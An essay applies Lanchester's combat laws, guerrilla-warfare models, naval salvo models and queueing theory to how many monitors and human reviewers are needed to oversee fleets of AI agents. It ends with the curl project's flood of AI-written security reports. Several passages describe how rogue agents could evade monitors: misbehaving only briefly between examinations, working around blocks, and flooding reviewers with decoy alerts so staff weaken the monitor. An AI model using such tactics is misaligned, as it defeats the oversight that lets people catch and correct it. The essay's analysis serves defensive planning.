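
### Fights between animals

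Biologists can repeat a fight with different numbers on each side, which generals can't do with a battle. *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) describes how to do this with ants. The experimenter stages fights between workers from the same two colonies at several ratios and counts the survivors. A single exponent on the number of fighters should then give the same relative fighting ability at every ratio, apart from chance, and that exponent shows which version of Lanchester's law fits these ants.

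They expected the exponent to be lower than 2. An army's losses to rifle fire depend on how many people are shooting at it, but ants have to meet before they can fight, so their losses should depend on the numbers on both sides. Crowding also matters, because two ants may kill an opponent much faster than one can, while a tenth may have little room to attack.

They also expected individual ability to matter more than it does in Lanchester's equations. A better rifle kills more of the enemy but does not stop bullets, whereas a stronger ant both kills faster and is harder to kill. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore give ability an exponent of its own:

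strength = ability^*λ* × numbers^*θ*

The square law has *λ* = 1 and *θ* = 2, so a group that is outnumbered four to one needs 16 times the ability. If ability works equally well in attack and defence, and each side's numbers affect losses equally, then *λ* = 2 and *θ* = 1, and twice the ability is enough. Monitors may be more like ants than riflemen, because a monitor that understands code better should both catch more sabotage and be harder to fool. If so, a calculation that counts quality only once, as both of Lanchester's laws do, will overstate the value of large numbers of weak monitors.

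In 2005, Plowes and Adams published the first such test, which used fire ants. The ants' casualties did not fit the square law, and a group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its size.

In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) staged 27 battles in petri dishes between workers from paired colonies, at ratios of 40 to 10, 25 to 25 and 10 to 40. The two laws predict very different losses at the uneven ratios. If individuals are equally strong, 40 termites should lose about one of their number in wiping out 10 under the square law, and 10 under the linear law. The results fell somewhere between the two, with the larger side having an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

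They also filmed the fighting and found that each termite killed more effectively when it had nestmates around it. Numbers therefore counted more than proportionally, but not through the mechanism Lanchester described, which the films did not show. This makes it risky to extrapolate, because a curve that fits for the wrong reason at 40 against 10 may be badly wrong at 4,000 against 10.

### Open ground and narrow passages

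Lanchester's theory predicts that narrow ground takes away the advantage of numbers. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested this first in the video game Age of Empires II and then with real ants.

*Ant warfare* (2023), the three researchers' own account, describes how they set a small army of strong soldiers, called Teutonic Knights, against growing numbers of weaker Swordsmen in the game. On open ground the Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen. On a map where water forced the attackers through narrow gaps, nine Knights could kill up to 70. Nobody had programmed Lanchester's laws into the game. The pattern came from how the soldiers moved and crowded each other.

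The live experiment pitted 20 Australian meat ants, each about 8 millimetres long, against between 5 and 200 Argentine ants, each about 2 millimetres long. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers, and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor to form lanes. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with lanes. But *Ant Battles*, in the trade magazine Professional Pest Manager, points out that the meat ants won every battle and all the Argentine ants died each time, even when they outnumbered the meat ants ten to one. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about losses but doesn't locate a break-even ratio.

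Another experiment found less of an effect. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes fights between fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and others with fewer large ones. If tunnels cancel the advantage of numbers, the colonies of small workers should have had a higher death rate in tunnels than in the open, but the difference was not significant.

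Biologists have also applied the laws to animals that chase each other off without killing. In *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish*, Černý, Lee and colleagues (2018) watched 23 kinds of fish on a reef in French Polynesia and recorded which ones displaced which. The linear law did better than the square law, but body size alone did better than either. At least 389 of the 485 encounters were between single fish, where the two laws make the same prediction, so few encounters could help separate them. Černý and colleagues criticise an earlier study of ants for relying on one-against-one contests.

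The equivalent of narrow ground in AI oversight is a gateway that every agent's action must pass through before it takes effect. Agents that arrive one at a time can't combine against a monitor as the Swordsmen combined against the Knights. The quality of the monitors should then matter more, relative to their number, than it would if many agents could act against a monitor at once. The gateway doesn't help against agents that have found a way around it.

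### The three-to-one rule

Long before anyone fitted exponents, soldiers had a rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's troops to take a prepared position. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019), a study by a US Army officer, traces such ratios to the nineteenth century. In an 1863 letter, Abraham Lincoln reasoned from the forces defending Richmond to those Washington would need. German doctrine at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 called for three to one against a defender with equal training, equipment and morale. The US Army's 2016 field manual still listed the ratio in a table of "historical minimum planning ratios".

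The German version came with conditions. Most later versions dropped them, and people who cite the rule can mean quite different things by it.

Some force ratios compare numbers of men, and others compare weighted strength. If an attacker has 1,000 men and 100 tanks, and the defender has 1,000 men and no tanks, the ratio of men is one to one. The ratio of weighted strength is three to one if each tank counts as 20 men, but two to one if each counts as 10. Because the result depends on the weight given to each tank, weighted strength is an unreliable measure, and computing power is a poor common unit for monitors and agents for much the same reason.

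People also disagree about what the three-to-one ratio means. Some take it as the point at which the attacker can expect to win, and others as only the point at which both sides lose the same share of their forces, which is a draw in Lanchester's terms. A draw at three to one means that each defender is three times as effective as an attacker under the linear law, or nine times under the square law, and the rule does not specify which it assumes.

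The largest ambiguity in the three-to-one rule is whether to count forces in one sector or across the whole theatre. Suppose a defender has 100 units, ten in each of ten sectors, and an attacker has only 66. The attacker puts four units in each of nine sectors and 30 in the tenth. It has three to one at the point of attack, while the defender has only 2.5 to one in each of the other sectors, despite having about 50% more units overall. Christian recounts a similar point from Lanchester, that the defender has the tactical advantage but the attacker chooses where to concentrate. In 1995, Paul Davis, a RAND analyst, studied how the rule carries over from a single sector to a whole theatre of war. The ratio an attacker needs across the theatre can be far below three to one if it can concentrate faster than the defender can respond.

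During the Cold War this became an argument about whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thought it could, partly because the attackers would need an advantage of about three to one where they tried to break through, and NATO could move enough reserves to deny them that advantage. Joshua Epstein, who built mathematical models of war, objected that attackers had often won with much less. He also thought a fixed ratio was the wrong kind of tool because it leaves out time. A defender who gives up ground may lose men more slowly, so both sides' decisions during a battle affect how it ends. The two men debated this in the journal *International Security* in 1989.

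Mearsheimer reasonably replied to the historical cases that the three-to-one rule applies at the point of attack. An attacker who won with a two-to-one advantage overall may have had five to one there, so the win does not refute the rule. But this reply also makes the rule hard to test, because most records give totals for the whole battle. If the rule holds only at the point of attack, the outcome depends on who can move forces there first, which is closer to Epstein's view of war than to a fixed ratio.

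Trevor Dupuy, the military historian whose data both sides could draw on, joined the exchange that year. He called the rule a crude rule of thumb, based only on the fact that attackers with such an advantage had usually won. He also complained that nobody had defined whether the ratio referred to men, weapons or firepower. These remarks appear in a summary by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which Christopher Lawrence, the Dupuy Institute's director, posted online in *AI and the 3-to-1 rule (AI issue #4)*. Lawrence complained that Copilot had missed the two most relevant books, one of them his own, but he did not dispute its account.

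### How often attackers win

The same summary gives success rates from 598 battles between 1600 and 1973. Dupuy's organisation compiled the data, and the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency analysed it.

| Attacker's strength in men | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| From 1.5 to one against the attacker, up to just under three to one in its favour | 58–63% |
| Three to one or better | 74% |

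Attackers reached three to one in only 17.7% of the battles (about 106). Using the rule to predict defeat for every attacker in the first row would have been wrong about three times in five. In the second row, the attacker failed about one time in four. The difference between the rows is probably too large to be chance, but it is small given how much larger the attackers' numerical advantage was in the second row. Within the first row, the success rate hardly changes even though the force ratio varies more than fourfold.

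At three to one, success rates rise by 11 to 16 percentage points from a level already above half, whereas a capacity threshold should produce a jump from low to high. Fain found that force ratios were poor predictors of success in 60 engagements in Italy, as they had been in the older battles Willard studied.

These figures probably understate how much numbers matter. Attackers usually choose whether to fight, and a commander who attacks without superior numbers normally has some other reason to expect success, such as surprise or a badly trained enemy. If those commanders had attacked at random, they would presumably have won less often.

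The table also cannot rule out sharp thresholds in individual battles. Suppose every battle had an exact break-even ratio, above which the attacker always won and below which it always lost, but that this ratio was one to two against raw recruits in an open field and six to one against veterans in a fortress. Across several hundred such battles, the success rate would still rise gradually with the attacker's numerical advantage, because the break-even ratio would differ between battles. The evidence is therefore strong against a single ratio for all battles, but much weaker against each battle having its own.

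Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) attributes much of the variation in battle outcomes to force employment, meaning how well an army uses cover, spreads out, and coordinates its infantry with its artillery. Two armies of the same size and with the same weapons can differ enormously in this. Monitors can too, since a hundred that check actions before they take effect are not equivalent to a hundred that read the logs the next morning, even though the force ratio is the same.

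### What a rule of thumb is good for

Armies keep the three-to-one rule because it is quick to use. Christian notes that more elaborate models need many inputs and take a long time to prepare, and that one of the most popular, the "correlation of forces and means", still produces a force ratio. The rule has some value as a first check. An officer who plans to attack a fortified town at a one-to-one ratio should at least have to explain why the town is an exception.

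People who rely on the rule may stop asking what explains it. Christian concludes that force ratios are invalid as planning tools and may limit what planners are willing to consider. That is too harsh given a 74% success rate, but fair given how armies have used the ratios. Developers have also used the rule as evidence for other models. The Dupuy Institute describes a training tool for the US Joint Staff whose developers checked its realism against four cases. One of these was the three-to-one rule itself, so a match would show only that the tool agreed with a belief about war.

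A rule such as "one monitor for every ten agents" could easily spread from company to company in the same way. It might have worked well where it began, with a particular monitor and agent, but the next company would copy the ratio without those conditions. Unlike generals, companies can repeat the contest under controlled conditions. They can run the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose with the same agents and tasks but half as many monitors, and count how much more sabotage gets through. They can do this a hundred times, and again whenever they change the agents or monitors. These tests could reveal a sharp break-even ratio for a given pairing of monitor and agent, if one exists.

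## Opponents who must be found before they can be stopped

Stopping an AI agent usually takes one command, but finding the right agent among thousands doing legitimate work is hard. Armies have the same trouble finding guerrillas, who hide in forests or among civilians, and military analysts have been adapting Lanchester's equations to such opponents for more than sixty years.

### Deitchman's guerrilla model

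Deitchman's *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962) combines aimed and unaimed fire in one model of a battle. Guerrillas waiting in ambush can see the regular soldiers and aim at them. The soldiers can't see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are, and they hit fewer guerrillas as fewer remain.

Let *B* be the number of regulars and *R* the number of guerrillas, and let each guerrilla put *r* regulars out of action per unit of time. The effect of hiding is easiest to see if the equations include the size of the hiding place, as in the treatment of unaimed fire by MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*. Suppose the guerrillas are spread over an area *A*, and each regular's fire covers an area *s* per unit of time. Then

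d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*sBR*/*A*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *R* from the right-hand side:

d*B*/d*R* = *rA*/*sB*, or *sB* d*B* = *rA* d*R*

Integrating from the start of the battle gives

½*s*(*B*₀² − *B*²) = *rA*(*R*₀ − *R*)

The regulars win if they still have soldiers left when *R* reaches zero, which means that

*B*₀²/*R*₀ > 2*rA*/*s*

The regulars' numbers are squared, as in the square law, but the guerrillas' numbers are not. The constant on the right grows in proportion to the area the regulars have to search.

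As an invented example, suppose each guerrilla hits one regular every ten days, each regular's fire covers 0.01 square kilometres a day, and the area is 100 square kilometres. The constant is then 2,000.

| Area (km²) | Guerrillas | Regulars needed to draw | Regulars per guerrilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 224 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 447 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 894 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 100 | 894 | 8.9 |

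Defeating the smallest band requires the highest force ratio, because random fire hits less often when there are fewer people to hit. Under the square law, the ratio would be the same in every row. A general who found five to one plenty in one campaign could lose the next at that ratio, with the same weapons and against the same kind of enemy, because there were fewer guerrillas or more forest.

Deitchman tried to explain why governments that had beaten guerrillas had needed so many more soldiers than their opponents. In Deitchman's model, guerrillas can defeat a regular force that has more men and better weapons overall. Deitchman thought regulars could win with suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but concluded that the high overall ratios of soldiers to guerrillas would be extremely difficult to reduce.

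Even brief concealment can decide a fight. Schaffer (1967), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, extended the model to ambushed soldiers who gradually work out where the shots are coming from and begin to aim. Without supporting weapons such as artillery, ambushers in these calculations usually beat forces 50% larger than their own, and often forces twice as large. Even when the ambushed soldiers fought back well, the ambush could succeed if the ambushers left before the larger force could use its advantage in numbers. Schaffer warned that such models could not predict the outcome of a whole insurgency, which also depends on politics and terror.

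### Seeing some of the targets

Most real forces know something about where their opponents are. Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, reviews a version of Deitchman's model that he developed with MacKay for this case. Let *g* be the quality of the regulars' information, from 0 to 1. A fraction *g* of their fire is aimed, and the rest goes into the area at random. If *b* is a regular's effectiveness at the start of the battle, the guerrillas' losses are

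d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*[*g* + (1 − *g*)*R*/*R*₀]

The model is ordinary aimed fire when the regulars have full information and Deitchman's model when they have none. Without information, they need twice the effectiveness they would need with full information. Atkinson and colleagues found the same doubling for a side that cannot tell which targets are already out of action. Partial information removes much of this disadvantage. The regulars need about 65% more effectiveness than with full information at *g* = 0.1, about 23% more at 0.5, and about 7% more at 0.8.

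These penalties look mild because *b* is the rate at the start, when the guerrillas are densest. A larger forest lowers *b* itself, and that loss is in addition to the doubling.

Kress also considers how to divide a budget between information and firepower. A small increase in firepower helps more than the same proportional increase in information, so the best split depends on what each costs. For AI monitors, finding a rogue agent costs far more than stopping it, because a company needs almost no computing power to stop an agent it has identified. Nearly all the money should therefore go into finding rogue agents, and oversight capacity is limited by how much activity the monitors can search and how well they search it.

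### When strikes create recruits

A soldier who fires at random in a forest mostly hits trees. Among civilians, the same soldier hits people, and some of their relatives may join the insurgents. Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, built this into a model. Suppose that *R* insurgents live in a population of *P* people. A fraction *g* of the government's strikes rests on good intelligence and hits insurgents. The rest hit people at random, so a share *R*/*P* of those strikes hits insurgents by luck. Each bystander harmed produces *θ* recruits on average. In the simplest version, as Kress presents it in the later review,

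d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*[*g* + (1 − *g*)*R*/*P*] + *θbB*(1 − *g*)(1 − *R*/*P*)

d*B*/d*t* = *α* − *rR*

The first term counts the insurgents hit, and the second counts the recruits. In the equation for the government's forces, *α* is the rate at which reinforcements arrive.

The number of soldiers, *B*, multiplies both terms of the first equation. It therefore drops out when the two terms balance, which happens at

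*R* = *P*[1 − 1/((1 − *g*)(1 + *θ*))]

If this number is positive, the insurgency's size moves towards it. The government can drive a larger insurgency down to that level, but its strikes make a smaller one grow. Doubling the number of soldiers would only speed this up. The number is positive whenever *g* is below *θ*/(1 + *θ*), and in that range the government cannot eradicate the insurgency with a force of any size. At best it can contain the insurgents, and it fails to do even that if they kill soldiers faster than new ones arrive.

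Suppose a million people live in the country and every ten bystanders harmed produce one recruit, so *θ* is 0.1. The critical value of *g* is then one in eleven, or about 9.1%. If 8% of strikes rest on good intelligence, the insurgency settles at about 11,900 people. At 9% it settles at about 1,000, and at 10% the government can wipe it out. The sharp threshold is in the accuracy of the strikes, not in the number of troops.

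Troop numbers matter again above the threshold. With intelligence at 10%, a hundred strikes on a small insurgency remove ten insurgents and harm ninety bystanders, who produce nine recruits, so the insurgency shrinks by about one. This slow progress gives the insurgents time to wear down the army, and Kress notes that they win if there are enough of them at the start. A government with barely adequate intelligence might therefore still need a very large force.

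So far *g* has been constant. In practice a shrinking insurgency probably leaves fewer traces and gives informants less to report. When Kress and Szechtman let the quality of intelligence fall with the number of insurgents, the insurgency never disappears. At some low number the strikes become so inaccurate that they create as many insurgents as they remove, and the government can at best hold the insurgency at that number.

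The result depends heavily on *θ*, which nobody can measure well and which surely differs between villages that support the government and villages that hate it. Insurgencies also end through negotiation or exhaustion, which the equations leave out. The equations are more convincing as an explanation of why extra troops can fail than as a forecast for any particular war.

Accuracy also determines how much harm bystanders suffer when nobody joins the insurgents. Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, treat a war in which the stronger side takes few losses. The intensity of its attacks again cancels out. If militants are a small share of the population, the percentage of civilians who become casualties by the time the last militant has been hit is

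(1 − *g*)/*g* × the militants' original percentage of the population

For the war in Gaza, they use *g* = 1/3, based on estimates they call highly uncertain. The percentage of civilian casualties would then be twice the militants' original percentage of the population. At that level of accuracy, making 1% of all strikes accurate instead of random would lower total civilian casualties by about 4.5%.

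### Twenty per thousand, or ten to one

Military planners have usually used simpler rules. The older one is that a government needs about ten soldiers for every guerrilla. Thiel (2011) tries to debunk it in *COIN Manpower Ratios* and quotes a 1994 version in which the government must "expend ten times as much" as the insurgents. That could as easily mean money as soldiers, so the rule's units are unclear, as they are in the three-to-one rule.

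The newer rule calls for 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, regardless of the number of insurgents. People usually trace it to Quinlivan's *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Quinlivan argued that most of the force in a counterinsurgency guards villages, runs checkpoints and cuts off the supplies guerrillas get from the population, rather than chasing guerrillas, and that this work grows with the number of people. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, who called the belief in ten or twelve soldiers per guerrilla "a dangerous illusion" when writing about the British campaign in Malaya in 1966.

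The evidence was a set of historical cases, with force sizes that included police as well as soldiers. The United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times, and the American force that policed its zone of occupied Germany had 2.2 per 1,000. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States sent 6.6 per 1,000 to the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya and about 20 in Northern Ireland, where it kept them for more than 25 years.

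Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that they did not always end in success. He considered enough troops necessary for success but not sufficient. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual nevertheless gave 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents as the density often considered the minimum. The manual warned that any figure depended on the situation, and it rejected fixed ratios of troops to insurgents.

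The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested these ideas in 2011 on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. He measured the size of the government's force relative to the population and in other ways. He found no level of manpower that reliably separated successes from failures, and no support for 20 per 1,000 in particular.

Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, writes that recent studies generally agree that more manpower is associated with better outcomes. This can be true even if Friedman is right about thresholds. One regression on past campaigns estimated a 50% chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75% chance with 40. That is two and a half times as many troops for a gain of only 25 percentage points, and the estimated chance of success doesn't jump at 20 troops per 1,000.

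The Dupuy Institute examined 83 cases and found that outcomes depended on the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. This may be weaker support for the older rule than it seems, because governments reach that ratio most easily against small insurgencies, which may be easier to beat for other reasons. The finding also doesn't mean that governments with lower ratios usually lost.

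According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), the US Army's Center for Army Analysis studied 42 insurgencies and refused to use troops per insurgent because the counts of insurgents were too unreliable. It used troops per inhabitant instead. Inhabitants are easier to count, but that alone does not make troops per inhabitant the right ratio.

The two rules can give very different troop numbers. In a country of a million people, the newer rule, based on inhabitants, gives 20,000 troops however many insurgents there are. The older rule, based on insurgents, gives 5,000 troops for 500 insurgents and 40,000 for 4,000. The rules agree only when there are exactly two insurgents per 1,000 inhabitants.

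Each rule suits a different job. If the troops are guarding villages, the army needs enough of them to cover every village, whether there are 500 insurgents or 4,000. If the troops already know where the insurgents are and only have to fight them, the number of insurgents matters more. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* supports this distinction, finding that strategies built around protecting the population need a higher density of troops than strategies aimed at the enemy. It also finds that campaigns abroad need a higher density than campaigns at home.

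Deitchman's model falls between the two rules. Solving its winning condition for the regulars gives

*B*₀ > √(2*rAR*₀/*s*)

The force needed grows with the square root of the product of the country's area and the number of guerrillas. If a country is twice as large and has twice as many guerrillas, the government needs twice as many troops, so both the older and newer rules would appear to work in a comparison of only these two countries. Both would fail if the guerrillas' share of the population changed. Doubling the guerrillas in the same country would raise the number of troops needed by 41%, but the older rule would double it and the newer rule would leave it unchanged.

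### Searching among harmless agents

Most AI agents cannot hurt the monitors that look for them, so *r* is zero in Deitchman's equations too, and what matters is how long the search takes. The number of adversarial agents still running falls according to

*R* = *R*₀*e*^(−*sBt*/*A*)

Here *A* is the total number of agents, harmless ones included, and *sB* is the number that the monitors can examine per hour.

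Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and its monitors examine 5,000 an hour, chosen at random. For simplicity, assume that monitors recognise every rogue agent they examine and stop it permanently. Half the rogue agents will be gone after about 14 hours, and 99% after almost four days. These times are the same whether there were ten rogue agents at the start or 10,000, even though the monitors can examine 500 agents an hour for every rogue one in the first case and only half an agent in the second.

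The useful ratio in this example is therefore monitoring capacity to all activity. If the company doubles its number of agents without adding monitors, each rogue agent will run twice as long on average, 40 hours instead of 20. A company that sized its monitoring to the number of rogue agents it caught last year would badly misjudge how much it needs, especially if it caught few because it searched slowly.

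The number of rogue agents still affects the total harm, as it did when the monitors always knew where to find their targets. If the company doubles its fleet and the same share goes rogue, it again needs four times as many monitors to keep the total harm the same.

A company can search more efficiently than soldiers firing into a forest, because its monitors can keep a list and never examine the same agent twice. They will then get through all 100,000 agents in 20 hours. But this works only if a rogue agent looks rogue whenever a monitor examines it. An agent that misbehaves for one minute a day can pass its examination and misbehave later, like a guerrilla who moves back into a village that the army has just searched. To catch it, the monitors have to read everything it does, so the size of the search depends on the number of actions instead of the number of agents.

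The company can also narrow the search. If only 2,000 of its agents have permission to change production code, monitors looking for sabotaged code can start with those, and the same capacity covers them in 24 minutes. A quick first check that picks out suspicious actions also narrows the search, provided it doesn't discard the adversarial ones. Armies use informants and aerial surveillance for this purpose, but they can't change the terrain, whereas a company largely decides where its agents can go and what records they leave.

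None of this helps with sabotage that monitors see but do not recognise, because *s* is then zero no matter how many copies the company runs.

A platform that moderates accounts, or a hospital that watches its network for intruders, faces the same search with less control over the size of the area. As the number of harmless users or the volume of ordinary traffic grows, finding each attacker takes more work, even if the number of attackers stays the same. Attackers may also enlarge the area on purpose, for instance by spreading one campaign across thousands of accounts.

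### Wrongly blocked work

Kress and MacKay's formula carries over directly to AI monitoring. When a monitor blocks a harmless action, the bystander is the person who needed the work done. If one agent in a thousand is rogue and one in ten of the agents the monitors stop is rogue, then stopping every rogue agent means wrongly stopping about 0.9% of the harmless ones. Running more monitors of the same accuracy stops the rogue agents sooner but does not change the percentage of harmless agents wrongly stopped.

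Stopping a harmless AI job by mistake does much less harm than hitting the wrong target in war. A company can restart the job and apologise for the delay, so it can accept many more mistakes than a decent army could. It can also pause an agent while a better monitor checks the case, which has no equivalent in an air strike.

Recruitment carries over less well to software, because a harmless program does not turn rogue when someone blocks its neighbour. Without recruitment, *θ* is zero, and so is the level at which an insurgency would settle in Kress and Szechtman's model. Any accuracy above zero would then eventually eliminate the rogue agents, so Kress and Szechtman's pessimism about eradication doesn't apply to software that stops when told to.

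It may apply to agents that keep trying after they are blocked. An agent that a monitor has wrongly blocked might look for a way around the block to finish its assignment, which is adversarial activity even if the assignment was innocent. If one wrong block in ten led to this, *θ* would again be 0.1. If fewer than one block in eleven then stopped a rogue agent, the monitoring would create more adversarial activity than it removed. The company can change *θ* in a way no government can, by having blocked agents stop and ask a person for help and testing beforehand how many of them do.

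People's behavior is harder to change than an AI system's. Employees whose work keeps getting blocked may move it to unmonitored tools, and users whom a platform has wrongly banned may stop reporting abuse. Few of these people will become adversaries, but their actions make adversaries harder to find, so the harm is to *g*, the quality of the defender's information, rather than to *θ*.

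## When reviewers are overloaded

A monitor can raise all the right alerts and still fail because nobody has time to deal with them. Two models of overload, one from naval warfare and one from telephone exchanges, produce sharp capacity thresholds from simple assumptions.

### Missiles and interceptors

Ships can shoot down missiles, unlike bullets. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, allows for this and calculates a battle one salvo at a time. Suppose that *R* Red ships fire *a* missiles each, that *B* Blue ships can each stop *d* of them, and that it takes *h* hits to put a ship out of action. One salvo then costs Blue

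(*aR* − *dB*)/*h* ships

or nothing at all if Blue can stop every missile.

A fleet of ten ships, each able to stop three missiles, is unharmed by a salvo of 30. If 40 arrive, ten get through, and if two hits disable a ship, the fleet loses five ships. The other five can stop only 15 of the next 40 missiles, and the remaining 25 are more than enough to disable them all. If the attacker can keep firing, even one missile per salvo more than the fleet can stop is enough to defeat it. At 30 missiles per salvo, the fleet survives for as long as its interceptors last, but at 31 every ship is disabled after four salvos, counting a ship with one hit as half a ship.

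Blue is safe as long as the number of missiles its ships can stop (*dB*) is at least the number Red's ships fire (*aR*). If each Red ship fires four missiles and each Blue ship stops three, Blue needs four ships for every three of Red's. This is a true threshold in the force ratio, with no squared terms. A ship that is twice as good at firing, intercepting and surviving hits is worth exactly two ordinary ones.

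The curve bends this sharply only because the model's interceptors never miss and never fire at a missile that another ship has already hit. If one interceptor in ten fails, an average of three in 30 missiles hit, and harm begins well before the nominal limit.

An AI monitor is like these ships if it must answer within a fixed time and lets through whatever it has not checked. If it can check 1,000 actions a second and 1,200 arrive in one second, 200 go through unchecked. The operator can prevent this by holding actions until they are checked, which is impossible with missiles, but this also delays harmless work.

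### How queues grow

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang founded the theory of queues in the early twentieth century, to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. Its central quantity is *utilisation*, the share of the reviewers' time that the incoming work takes up:

utilisation = cases per day / (reviewers × cases each can review per day)

When utilisation is above 1, the backlog grows without limit. The same happens at exactly 1 if arrivals vary at all, because reviewers can't get back the time they lose on a quiet morning. Below 1 the backlog stays finite, but waits lengthen steeply well before the limit. For one reviewer, with cases that arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, the average wait is

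utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average time per review

At 50% utilisation, a case waits as long as one review takes. At 80% it waits four times as long, at 90% nine times and at 99% ninety-nine times.

A team that shares a queue can run closer to the limit, because a case waits only when everyone is busy at once. The usual guide is the square-root rule. If *W* is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy all day, the team should have about

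*W* + *s*√*W*

reviewers, where *s* reflects how much waiting is acceptable. When *s* is 1, a little over a fifth of cases have to wait, and when it is 2, about one in 37. With *s* at 1, a team with enough work for 100 people needs ten to spare, and one with enough for 10,000 needs only 100. Large teams can therefore run with proportionally less slack, but they also have less warning before they fall behind.

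### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are adversarial. Its monitor has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags nine of the adversarial actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. If one person can review 50 alerts a day, reviewing all 1,009 would take 20.2 people.

Twenty reviewers fall behind by nine alerts a day, but 21 can keep up. With 21, four in five alerts wait, but the average wait is about nine minutes if alerts arrive at random through an eight-hour day. The square-root rule suggests 25 reviewers, which would cut the average wait to about half a minute. Real alerts come in bursts, such as after a software update, so a sensible company would want more spare capacity than the rule gives.

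| What changes | Alerts per day | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,009 | 21 |
| Recall rises from 90% to 100% | 1,010 | 21 |
| Ten times as many adversarial actions | 1,090 | 22 |
| The false alarm rate doubles | 2,009 | 41 |
| The number of agents doubles, and the same share of actions is adversarial | 2,018 | 41 |

Increasing adversarial activity tenfold requires one more reviewer, while doubling the false alarm rate requires twenty more. The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms, which is the false alarm rate times the amount of harmless activity. A ratio of reviewers to adversarial actions is useless here, since it is about two to one in the first row and one to five in the third. Fayyazi and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 7–14% on cases they had built to be hard to tell apart, and those rates would require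 at least 1,400 reviewers.

How sharply a team fails depends on what it does with the alerts it doesn't have time to review. Suppose 21 reviewers face 2,009 alerts a day. If they take the oldest first and discard nothing, after 30 days the queue holds nearly 29,000 alerts, about 27 days' work, and every alert they open is too old to be much use. If they instead discard the excess at random each evening, they read just over half the alerts and catch an average of 4.7 of the ten adversarial actions, down from nine. That loss is serious, but it grows gradually as false alarms increase, because discarding the excess prevents the backlog that causes the sharp failure.

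An adversary can take advantage of this by getting harmless actions flagged. Getting 1,000 flagged, a thousandth of the company's daily activity, would double the number of alerts. Each action may take an agent a few seconds to perform and a reviewer nearly ten minutes to check. In the salvo model, ten missiles do no harm to a fleet that can stop 30, but if 30 decoys fly with them and the ships can't tell them from the missiles, an average of 2.5 missiles get through.

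Decoys carry some risk for an agent inside a company, because 50 alerts from the same agent would draw attention to it. It would have to spread the alerts across other agents, perhaps by leaving files that make their work look suspicious. Decoys could still help the agent after they stop, because staff who tire of false alarms tend to make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers its recall for every agent.

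### The curl project

Finding things to review has become far cheaper than reviewing them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Security analysts also face large numbers of automated alerts, and Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts routinely miss critical ones.

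The curl project, which develops free software for transferring data, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own overload. The software has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven assessed them, and each report took from hours to several days.

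Many of the early AI-written reports were nonsense. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes what Stenberg tried. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People the project banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and in January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

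The reports then became accurate, which made the overload worse. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring. But a good report takes longer to assess than a bad one, and the team can't in good conscience ignore it. By May, more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). For several days in October there were about ten a day, according to his weekly email of October 24. Even if each report took only half a working day, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

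An accurate report may still not matter much. In November, OSS Scanner, a free service from Anthropic, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The curl team confirmed five, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The other 40 were false alarms as security alerts, but 36 of them were ordinary bugs that still needed fixing. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still pending.

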